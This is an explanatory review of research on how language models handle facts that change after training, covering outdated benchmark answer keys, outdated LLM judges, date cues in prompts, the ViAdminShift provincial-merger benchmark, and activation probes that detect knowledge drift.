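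For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AWS, the list of answers helped as much with facts that had never changed as with facts that had. A list can help with either kind, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and some correct choices are lucky guesses. Only the extra gain on changed facts, such as the 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku on outbreaks, suggests that the model had learned the newer fact but the older one interfered with recalling it.

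A more direct check looks at which option a model chose on questions where its written answer had been outdated. On average, the models picked the current answer in 32% of these cases for outbreaks, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The outdated answer was not always among the options, so the models could not always repeat it. On the multiple-choice questions that did include it, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was about 15 points lower for AWS and outbreaks than on the full set. The models therefore hold some newer facts that they don't give without seeing the options, but fewer than the raw gap suggests.

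### When the answer key goes out of date

The facts a test covers keep changing after its release. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China, not India, as the most populous country.

*When Benchmarks Age* measures how common such outdated keys are. Its researchers picked out the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers can change, and in July 2025 they searched the web for the current answers. Each question then had three answers to compare: the benchmark's, the web's and the model's. They defined three metrics, all as shares of these time-sensitive questions:

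- The *dataset drift score* is the share on which the benchmark and the web disagree.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share on which the model agrees with the web but not with the benchmark, and so loses a point for a current answer.
- The *temporal alignment gap* is the share on which the model agrees with the web minus the share on which it agrees with the benchmark. A positive gap means that the model is closer to the present than the benchmark is.

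| Benchmark (release) | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The alignment gap was positive for 70% of model-benchmark pairs. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the web on 37.0% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions items and the benchmark on 23.9%, a gap of 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −12 points on BoolQ, so its answers matched the benchmark's old answers more often than the web.

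The effect on a model's overall score is smaller than these percentages suggest. The highest misleading rate, 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, applies to a tenth of the benchmark and lowers the model's overall score by about 2.5 points. That could still change the order of two models with similar scores. In a test made up entirely of changed facts, the score would fall by the full misleading rate.

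The drift scores are probably too high as well. Human reviewers judged 89.5% of the web answers accurate, so even a benchmark that had not aged at all might show a drift of around 10%. The BoolQ drift score of 63.8% also conflicts with other numbers in the same study. If the benchmark and the web disagree on 63.8% of the questions, a model can match at most one of them on those questions, so its two agreement rates can add up to at most 136%. GPT-4o-mini's add up to 151%. Either the drift score is wrong or the language model that compared the answers was inconsistent.

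A test can become outdated even if its answer key stays correct. EvoWiki's uncharted facts were new to a model whose training ended in January 2024, but a model with a cutoff of June 2026 may have learned all of them. Control items can also change, and then they no longer work as controls. Tang and colleagues designed EvoWiki so that an evaluator can regenerate it from newer snapshots, with the three dates moved forward.

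How often a test's answer key needs checking depends on the questions. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) labelled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and by whether that pace is constant or depends on circumstances. An evaluator could use such labels to decide which answers to check before each run. Storing the models' replies and the date of each answer in the key also helps, because the evaluator can then correct the key and rescore the replies without running the test again.

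### When the judge is out of date

A language model used as a judge has its own knowledge cutoff. Suppose the answer key and the tested model both give Sanae Takaichi as Japan's prime minister, but the judge's knowledge ends in 2024. Although the judge only has to compare two names, it may mark the answer wrong because the answer contradicts what it learned in training.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judge models for this fault. They replaced the correct reference answers in four question sets with false ones and told the judges to mark against these references. With random replacements on FreshQA, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell especially sharply on answers that matched the new reference, which judges often rejected. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself believed,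 so the judges could do the task, but their own knowledge interfered when it conflicted with the reference.

A genuine update is less jarring than a random name. Lee and colleagues also tried plausible replacements, such as another goalkeeper for a goalkeeper, and GPT-4o fell only from 98.0% to 89.6% on FreshQA with these. Most of the other judges they list lost two points or less. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. But the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary version, losing 4 points instead of 28 with random replacements.

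It is unclear whether newer judges are safer. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also rejected answers that matched the supplied text but contradicted its own knowledge, and warns that the problem may grow in stronger models. But in Lee and colleagues' direct test, GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points on FreshQA with random replacements.

Control items don't reveal an outdated judge. Their answers haven't changed, so the judge marks them correctly and rejects current answers only on the changed items. This makes the tested model look as if it has stale knowledge. Evaluators should check the judge's marks on the changed items by hand, separately from the rest, because high overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated there.

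### Judges that check whether a document is in force

Some judges must check whether a document cited in an answer is still in force, which is harder than comparing the answer with a key. They often use a register of replacements, which may be incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the internet's technical standards, because their publisher records exactly which one replaced which.

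For each of 48 replacements they wrote an answer that wrongly cites the old standard, and three correct answers to go with it:

- one that cites the new standard;
- one that cites the old standard, but for a date before the new one existed;
- one that cites a different older standard, which a newer one has amended but not replaced.

A judge that objects to every old document will catch all the errors but wrongly reject the second kind of correct answer. A judge that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will wrongly reject the third kind. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave replacement as its reason for objecting.

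With a correct register, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The judges could still see the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. These are the errors they caught among those 24:

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete register | With the register and a warning that it is incomplete |
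|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The register made every judge worse on the cases where a second check would have been useful, and the judges did not comment on most of the errors they missed. Changing the register's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not get them to catch those errors again. The warning did for three of the judges, but it also brought back GPT-5.5's wrong objections. GPT-5.5 had wrongly objected to eight of the 48 amended standards with only the documents and to none with the register, then to eight again after the warning. It seems to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the register.

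Deleting a second random set of entries gave the same pattern. The study still covers only one collection, in which a new standard usually repeats much of the old one's abstract and often its title. The judges did worse without that resemblance. Working from the documents alone, Gemma caught 29 of 33 errors when the two titles were nearly identical and 2 of 15 when they differed. Contracts and regulations may look quite unlike the versions they replace, so judges could miss more errors there.

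The answers about earlier dates proved useful in a pilot run. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 errors, about as many as the best judges, but it also wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their date. After the researchers added two worked examples to its prompt, it flagged five of those correct answers.

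## Telling missing knowledge from an outdated default

The rate of stale answers doesn't show whether a model lacks the newer fact or has it but gives the older one by default. The difference affects the remedy, because a model that already has the newer fact may need only a date in the question.

An evaluator can try to tell missing knowledge from an outdated default by asking the question twice, once plainly and once with a temporal cue such as "as of October 2026". If the model switches to the newer answer when given the cue, it seems to have already learned that answer but defaulted to the older one. The cue can still help a model guess, though it doesn't display the answer as a multiple-choice question does.

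### A definition with a threshold

Hossain and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. They speak of *parametric temporal conflict* when a model's weights (its parameters) hold both versions of a fact and the model prefers the old one unless the question has a date. For a question *q* and a temporal cue *c*, the definition has two conditions:

P(old | *q*) > P(new | *q*)

P(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old | *q*, *c*)

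The old answer is more probable without the cue, but the new one is much more probable when the cue is present. In practice, Hossain and colleagues compare length-normalised log-probabilities and accept any lead for the new answer. The new answer must also reach their threshold of −3 with the cue, or they treat the newer fact as missing from that model.

In two invented cases, Tom Reyes replaced Anna Berg as a company's chief executive in 2021, and Ines Vidal replaced Carl Moss as a town's mayor the same year. The evaluator asks who holds each position, then asks again with "As of 2022" added.

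| Position | Old, no cue | New, no cue | Old, with date | New, with date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 | Conflict |
| Mayor | −0.8 | −5.9 | −1.1 | −5.6 | Missing knowledge |

The date raises Reyes from about 15% per token to 41%, which puts him ahead of Berg. It hardly changes the mayor's case, where Vidal stays below half a percent. The threshold excludes cases where the model barely connects either name with the position. If the date had pushed Moss down to −5.8, for example, Vidal would have led and satisfied the comparison.

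### How often base models hold both versions

Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 leadership changes from Wikidata between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They required the outgoing leader to have served at least 180 days, so that people had time to write about them. They tested four base models.

| Model | Transitions that pass the threshold | Conflicts among those | Conflicts that a date prefix resolves |
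|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% |

The rates depend somewhat on the threshold. Moving it from −2 to −4 lets more transitions through and lowers Llama's conflict rate from 13.9% to 8.7%.

The last column shows how often putting "In 2022:", or whichever year applied, before the question made the new answer more probable. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the newer fact but default to the older one. However, they had selected these cases because a similar cue, "As of 2022", had already switched the models to the newer answer. The 61 to 81% therefore measures how often the switch still happens when the cue is reworded. An instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact" resolved only 15 to 42% of cases.

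Some of the reversals may also be noise. Without a cue, the models preferred the old answer in only 53 to 54% of all transitions. Adding the date switched the preference from old to new in 2.4% of all transitions for the smallest model and 7.3% for Llama. The published totals imply that it also switched 1.9% and 2.8%, respectively, from new to old. The smallest model's changes nearly cancel out, as they would if the date had randomly reordered names with almost equal probabilities. Llama's reversals are more convincing because more than twice as many went towards the newer answer as away from it.

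The newer of the two answers may also be outdated. For example, one transition is from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France. For a model trained on text about Emmanuel Macron, both are wrong answers to a question about the current president. A conflict here means that the model ranks Sarkozy above Hollande, but it might still answer "Macron" when asked who is president now.

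When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely about conflict cases, the models named the newer holder only 1 to 15% of the time with the date prefix. Many replies named nobody, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models often continue questions this way because they haven't been trained to answer them, so the result doesn't refute the comparison of probabilities. But that comparison only shows which of two names a model prefers, which can differ from the answer a user would get.

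The four models also differ in which facts are in conflict. Of the 1,287 transitions on which at least one model had a conflict, only six were conflicts for all four, so an evaluator can't reuse one model's list for another. Hossain and colleagues could reverse many preferences by changing the models' internal states, but they could not reliably detect conflicts from those states.

### One reform and 67 models

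*ViAdminShift* tests deployed models on their written answers. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards (here including rural communes and townships) with 3,321. Official tables record what each old place became. Places that the reform left unchanged serve as controls.

The benchmark's 7,995 items are grouped by whether the ward changed and whether its province changed. Seven small models that did not know about the reform answered 73 to 91% of the questions correctly when neither had changed. When both had changed, they got at most 1% right, and 88 to 95% of their answers came from the old map. This contrast shows that the errors reflect outdated knowledge and not just weak knowledge of geography. It doesn't show that the models know the unchanged places well, because the control questions name the ward and a model can get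 credit by repeating it.

For the main experiment, the researchers asked which province a ward is in, using its old address. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. The basic set had 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name, and 40 control wards whose province had kept its name. Each question came in three forms:

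- with no cue;
- with a date after the reform ("as of", then the month and year);
- with the reform itself ("after the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units").

Before scoring the final run, the researchers wrote down two tests. The *knowledge gate* tests whether a model knows about the reform. To pass, the model must give the new province, and only the new province, for at least half of the merged wards when the reform is named. The *premise-leak check* tests whether models are guessing from the wording. Naming the reform must raise accuracy on merged wards by less than 15 points in models that fail the gate, and it must change accuracy on control wards by less than 10 points in all models.

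At least 20 of the 67 models passed the gate. Two others would have passed, but the researchers discarded their runs because more than a fifth of the outputs were empty. Of the 26 models run locally, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

When the question contained no cue, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the merged wards. Such a question would make most of these models look as if they lacked information about the reform. Eight of the 20 reached 100% when the question named the reform, and six did so when it gave only a date. The date was less effective for some weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 78% with the reform named but 20% with the date.

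The strict scoring makes some models look more outdated than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its plain answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually by giving the old province and then explaining the change. A user who reads the whole reply learns the new province, but software that extracts the first province named gets the old one. Models outside the Claude family almost never named both provinces.

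One objection to the questions is that somebody who writes an address with an abolished district may want an answer from the old map. The researchers therefore asked about wards by their new names, without districts, and looked at 120 names that exist on both maps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85 to 93%. The old address format therefore explains much of Opus and Fable's outdated behaviour, but not DeepSeek's.

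### When the cue supplies the answer

A model that knows nothing about the reform may still drop a ward's old province name when told that provinces have merged, and a neighbouring province is then a reasonable guess. Suppose it does this for every ward, and its accuracy on merged wards rises from 0 to 40%. That looks like recovered knowledge, but its accuracy on the control wards, whose province names did not change, falls to zero. A model that knows the reform should improve on the merged wards without losing accuracy on the controls.

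Three models that failed the gate seem to have guessed in this way. Naming the reform raised MiniMax-M3's score on merged wards from 0 to 43%, and the scores of two MiMo models from 0 to 21% and 19%. Given only a date, all three scored between 1 and 8%. *ViAdminShift* therefore treats the effect of the date as the main estimate of how much knowledge a model holds but doesn't use, and the effect of naming the reform as an upper bound. The gate relies on naming the reform, which is the more suggestive cue. Since a model that was apparently guessing reached 43%, one that barely passes at 50% may also have got part of its score by guessing.

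Even a bare date can cause errors in a model that has learned about the reform. With either cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some control wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on the controls by 18 to 21 points. In separate questions about the ward's own name, Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on unrenamed wards fell by 22 points with the date and 33 with the reform. These models have learned that much of the map changed and apply that knowledge too widely. Neither cue changed accuracy on the province-level controls by more than three points for DeepSeek, GPT-6, GPT-5.5 or the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models that passed the gate.

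Extra words may also change an answer regardless of their meaning. To test this, the researchers put an empty phrase in front of the question. When the question left out the old province, the phrase added at most five points to strict accuracy, so the date's much larger effect on that version came from its meaning. When the question included the old province, the phrase raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that gave the new province first from 65% to 92%, so part of the date's apparent effect on that model had nothing to do with time.

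The condition without a cue may also contain a date that the evaluator never sees. Many providers insert today's date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. GPT-5.5 gave the current date in all seven checks on the service used for *ViAdminShift*, and Muse-Glimmer's standard template includes it. Muse-Glimmer gave only the new province for 55% of plain questions when the template included the date, and for 9% when it didn't.

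Changing this hidden date can alter answers to questions that do not depend on it. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, varied only the date for nine models and found differences of up to 14% in mathematics scores and 7% in code generation. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that switching between two plausible dates changed the answers to a median of 6.6% of test items from right to wrong or the reverse. A few reversals after adding a cue are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. An evaluator can estimate this noise by comparing a model's answers under two dates for which the correct answers are the same.

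### Where to put the date

The easiest way for a company to give its assistant the date would be to state it once, in the system prompt. *ViAdminShift* tested this with 80 merged wards and left the old province out of the question, so a model had to recall the old province instead of copying it. With no date in the prompt, the models gave only the old province in 78 to 100% of cases. The table shows how often they still did so when the prompt gave a date after the reform.

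| Date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is…" in the system prompt | 68–100% for ten of twelve models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of…" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

Most of the exceptions with reasoning off were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the old province in 19% of cases when the date was in the system prompt and in 1% when it was in the question.

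These two conditions differ in wording as well as position, so the researchers also swapped the phrases. Moving the same "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Putting the "as of" instruction into the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse. Position therefore seems to matter more than wording. One possible explanation is that models treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, but use a date in the question to choose which version of the map to apply. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a prompted date changes the year a model states but almost never the year its verb tenses imply, which also suggests that a model can register a date without applying it everywhere.

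Giving the models a tool for looking up the date did not help much. With reasoning off, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions and then gave the old province every time.

Reasoning makes adding a date to the question more effective, but it doesn't remove the outdated default. When the question included a date, reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's strict accuracy from 20% to 94%. On plain questions, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict accuracy from 51% to 9%, largely because the model began to name both provinces, with the old one first. Evaluators should also check whether the model reasoned, because some services returned reasoning on nearly every item even though the researchers had switched it off.

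The researchers designed the date-placement experiments after seeing the main results, and most of the figures come from single runs. The wards also share only a few dozen province mergers, so 80 wards provide less information than 80 unrelated facts would. *ViAdminShift* estimates that its sets of 80 can detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and that a result of 0 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. For several models, the evidence strongly supports the large gap in results between putting the date in the system prompt and putting it in the question, but it does not strongly support small differences between models.

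### Knowing the province but not the ward

A model can know the new province and still not know the rest of the new address. Even without a cue, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But when the question named the reform and asked for the new ward, Opus was right 65% of the time, Fable 46% and GPT-6 40%. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer knew the new province for 68 to 84% of merged wards, but knew the new name of at most 4% of renamed wards. Empty replies lowered some of these scores, Fable's the most.

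A model that has learned a ward's old province and which provinces merged can work out the new province. The ward's new name doesn't follow from the merger, so the model has to learn it separately, and far fewer texts mention it. The new map was also public for only a few weeks before it took effect, so if a model's training ended in that period, its data may include the headlines but not the lists of wards. The same reply can therefore combine an outdated default about the province with missing knowledge about the ward. Supplying a date can correct the province, but correcting the ward requires newer text or a lookup table.

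### Asking a model to answer from the past

A cue can also refer to an earlier date. For example, a model that knows about Donald Trump's second term should name Joe Biden as president when asked to answer as of 2022. Forecasting researchers want such instructions to work so that they can test models on past events.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models that their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The instruction worked on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70% of questions about the meanings of words, such as "TikTok" before the app existed. It worked on only 19.2% of questions where the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. The pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came later, so a model that answers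 "2021" is still using what it learned about 2020.

The 19.2% depends heavily on the test and the model. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 48 to 72% of the same questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused one of the prompts on GPT-4o and found a success rate of 57%, compared with the 14% Gao and colleagues had found. Both groups counted any answer other than the later one as a success, but Asai and colleagues offered four options instead of two, so random guessing would succeed 75% of the time instead of 50%. They also removed questions that any of their models got wrong without the instruction. When they required the exact earlier answer, GPT-4o still scored 50.5%, so the number of options can't explain the whole difference.

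Asai and colleagues improved the results by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its year. They tested this on 900 wars, battles and other events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, asking whether each had ever occurred. With a cutoff up to nine years before the event, the plain instruction worked 67 to 75% of the time and the extended one 89 to 91%. Naming a battle suggests that it took place, so these questions also have a premise leak. General step-by-step reasoning helped on these events but halved GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions, from 50.5 to 25.1%.

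*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models use less knowledge from after a given date when told to "use only information available before" that date than when told to "assume today is" that date. Neither kind of instruction reliably keeps later knowledge out. *TEMPO* (2026) found that, in stock-ranking tests, models given a cutoff date still cited later closing prices.

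Later knowledge can also affect an answer without appearing in it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* told nine models to answer forecasting questions using only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on outcomes they could have learned in training and outcomes from after it. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in forecasting error between the two groups (91% for business questions, but 33% for politics). The models' written reasoning contained almost no references to forbidden knowledge, and reasoning models had larger gaps than the others. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the result.

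In *ViAdminShift*, models gave the old province alone in 80 to 100% of answers when the system prompt said the date was 1 January 2025. This shows little about most of the models, since they gave the old province even without the date. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative, because without the date it gave the old province alone in just 6% of answers. But the forecasting tests show that a model that gives the old answer on request may still use the newer fact elsewhere.

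To measure how often an uninformed model would guess the new answer from the cue, an evaluator therefore needs a model that lacks the fact. Telling a newer model to ignore the fact is not enough. Older releases from the same developer are a practical choice. Of the 13 Claude models that *ViAdminShift* tested, the four oldest gave the new province for at most 5% of merged wards under any cue.

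## Detecting outdated facts from a model's internal states

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with a list of old and new facts. No such list exists for most questions people ask a deployed model. For those questions, a detector that identified probably outdated answers from the model's internal state would let the system search the web before replying.

### Activations, probes and interventions

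A model keeps a list of numbers for every token it processes. Each layer reads this list, adds to its numbers, and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream* and its values at a given layer the *activations*. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the list has 2,048 numbers and passes through 28 layers.

A linear probe turns those numbers into a probability. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

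ŷ = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* the constant. For example, with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels and test the probe on others. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score.

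A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *When and How Long?* (2026) describes a probe that recovers the day of the year from a model's activations. Deleting the probe's direction has no effect on the model's answers about durations, but deleting four other directions at the same layer ruins them.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out what affects its answers. *Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another, and *steering* adds a multiple of a chosen direction to them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about events after its cutoff. On questions that the model had answered wrongly, steering towards refusal made 97% of the replies open with words such as "As of",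 though only 30% ended as refusals. Random directions of the same length had no such effect at that strength, so the effect depended on the direction and not just the size of the change.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

The model's uncertainty is an obvious signal to try, but it can miss outdated facts. The training text may have stated an outdated fact many times, so the model can recall it fluently. Researchers often measure uncertainty as entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

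In Elbadry and colleagues' data, mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall (naming somebody who had left the position before the cutoff) and 2.93 for confabulations. Stale answers were less certain than correct ones on average, but about 31% of them were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if the two groups were equally confident. Entropy therefore carries some information, but it is a poor way to detect stale answers. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of them on average, ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5.

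Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree doesn't reliably reveal outdated facts, because the model tends to repeat the same outdated name. The probability it assigns to the answer's tokens is not a much better signal. Kazei found that this probability averaged about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether eleven methods based on uncertainty or correctness could separate questions whose answers had changed from questions whose answers had not. The methods' average AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. This may be partly because models such as Llama-2 rarely answered the unchanged questions correctly either, so their uncertainty could have been high in both groups. Uncertainty might be a better signal for facts that the model had demonstrably learned.

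### A probe trained on change

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe to detect the change itself. Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question is about who was a head of government, coach, chair or owner in a given year from 2010 to 2026. A question counts as drifted for a model if the correct holder for that year took over after the model's cutoff. For example, Luis Enrique became coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in July 2023, so a question about its coach in 2026 is drifted for Llama-2 but not for the newer Qwen-2.5.

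The probe uses the activations at the first token of the model's answer. The researchers trained one probe for each layer of six instruction-trained models and reported the best layer. They kept all questions about the same fact together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't score well just by memorizing that fact's label.

A probe can do well just by reading the year in the question. For a model trained in 2022, the answer to a question about 2012 can't have changed since training, but the answer to a question about 2026 probably has. To limit this effect, the researchers repeated the probe's training and testing using only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

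| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

The restriction lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average and changed the best layer in five of the six models. The restriction probably doesn't fully remove the influence of the year, because more positions have new holders by 2026 than by 2024. Probes scored higher on models with earlier cutoffs, which leave a longer span of years to test. A remaining effect of the year could explain this, but so could the smaller number of usable questions for models with later cutoffs.

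The gap between 0.83–0.95 for the drift probe and 0.49–0.57 for the other methods is also partly because only the drift probe was trained on drift labels. One of the other methods, SAPLMA, is a small neural network trained to recognise false statements. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on drift labels, its average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Most of the drift probe's advantage therefore comes from the labels rather than its design.

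A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation among the drifted questions, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This could help an evaluator decide whether a model once had the right answer. The result for Qwen-2.5 is based on only 18 stale answers across training and testing, and its confidence interval is 0.76 to 0.98.

### Is drift separate from correctness and uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that existing methods fail because drift has its own direction in the activations, at right angles to correctness and uncertainty. They trained probes for all three properties and compared them in five ways:

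- The cosine between the drift probe's weights and those of either other probe was at most 0.136, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction.
- The drift probe's scores correlated only weakly with the other two probes' scores, at 0.20 or less.
- Deleting the correctness and uncertainty directions and retraining the drift probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.001.
- Deleting ten directions for either property changed it by less than 0.013.
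- The differences between the groups' average activations overlapped much more, with cosines of up to 0.60 between drift and uncertainty, but the trained probes stayed close to right angles.

The small cosines are weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Kazei found two directions 81° apart that both made Qwen3-1.7B open its replies with a refusal, so directions can be almost perpendicular and still have the same effect. The deletion tests are more convincing, because the drift probe's AUROC should have fallen if the probe had depended on correctness or uncertainty.

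But a probe could pass all five tests without detecting change. Activations also encode the year in the question, the kind of position and how familiar the club or company is, and a probe could use only those.

### What the probe could be using

A model's weights can't record an event that happened after its training. Suppose two football clubs look alike in the training text, and one dismisses its coach without warning a month after the cutoff. The model's internal states can't show which club it was. The probe must therefore predict change from what the model learned in training or from the question itself.

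One possible cue is that some positions change hands more often than others. Here is an invented example for a model with a cutoff in 2022, with 100 questions in each row:

| Question | Changed since the cutoff | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Head coach in 2026 | 95 | 5 |
| Head coach in 2024 | 60 | 40 |
| Head of government in 2026 | 60 | 40 |
| Head of government in 2024 | 20 | 80 |

A detector that scores each question by the share of its row that changed has an AUROC of 0.79. It uses only the position and the year, not the particular team or country.

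Models encode information about whether a relation can change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) trained linear probes to separate relations that change, such as a player's club, from relations that don't, such as a place of birth. The probes were right 74 to 89% of the time on relations they had not seen in training, compared with 60 to 64% for a classifier that used only the wording of the questions. All four relations in the drift dataset can change, so a drift probe would need to make finer distinctions, such as between coaches and owners.

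The length of a tenure could be another cue, since a prime minister near the end of a term is more likely to have left by the following year than one who has just won an election. Activations may also reflect how recently a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of invented names, one after another. Probes could distinguish the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train the probes. When the researchers mixed the sets from the start, accuracy fell to chance (50%). Developers usually mix old and new text in the main stage of training, so this cue may matter only for models that had a later stage on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues found several knowledge breaks in many models, which suggests that such stages are common. These breaks also make the drift labels less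 reliable, because the labels are based on a single cutoff date for each model.

The model's familiarity with a club or company may also matter. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar names explain some of the overlap between the groups' average activations. They argue that a trained probe learns to ignore such features.

The results rule out one simpler explanation, that the probe recognises any answer naming a former holder. In all six models, its average score was positive for stale recall but negative when the model named a former holder and the correct answer had not changed since the cutoff. The probe could still be relying on the other cues, because the same four relations appear in both training and testing, and the researchers report no comparison matched for tenure or familiarity.

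They also don't report a baseline classifier trained on the question's text alone. Kazei shows why such a baseline matters. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, a probe of the model's activations could tell with 98% accuracy whether a question concerned events before or after the cutoff. Classifiers that saw only features of the question reached 94 to 95%, mostly because the later questions mentioned a recent year. The activations therefore added about three percentage points, compared with 7.4 points when the task was to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer.

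### The same question put to two models

Elbadry and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out all such cues at once. They asked pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. For the Paris Saint-Germain question, Llama-2's probe should give a high score and Qwen-2.5's a low one. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8% of cases. Because the questions were the same, the researchers conclude that the probes read each model's own knowledge.

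The models were given the same questions, but each had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Two classifiers given only the text would also disagree about the same question if one were trained on labels for a 2022 cutoff and the other on labels for a 2024 cutoff. The first would learn that coaches named for 2024 had usually taken over after the cutoff, and the second would learn that they usually had not.

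The probes had probably also trained on many of these questions, because the comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 uses 985 questions and the held-out fifth of the dataset contains about 700. This overlap may be why the results are much closer to perfect than those in the main test.

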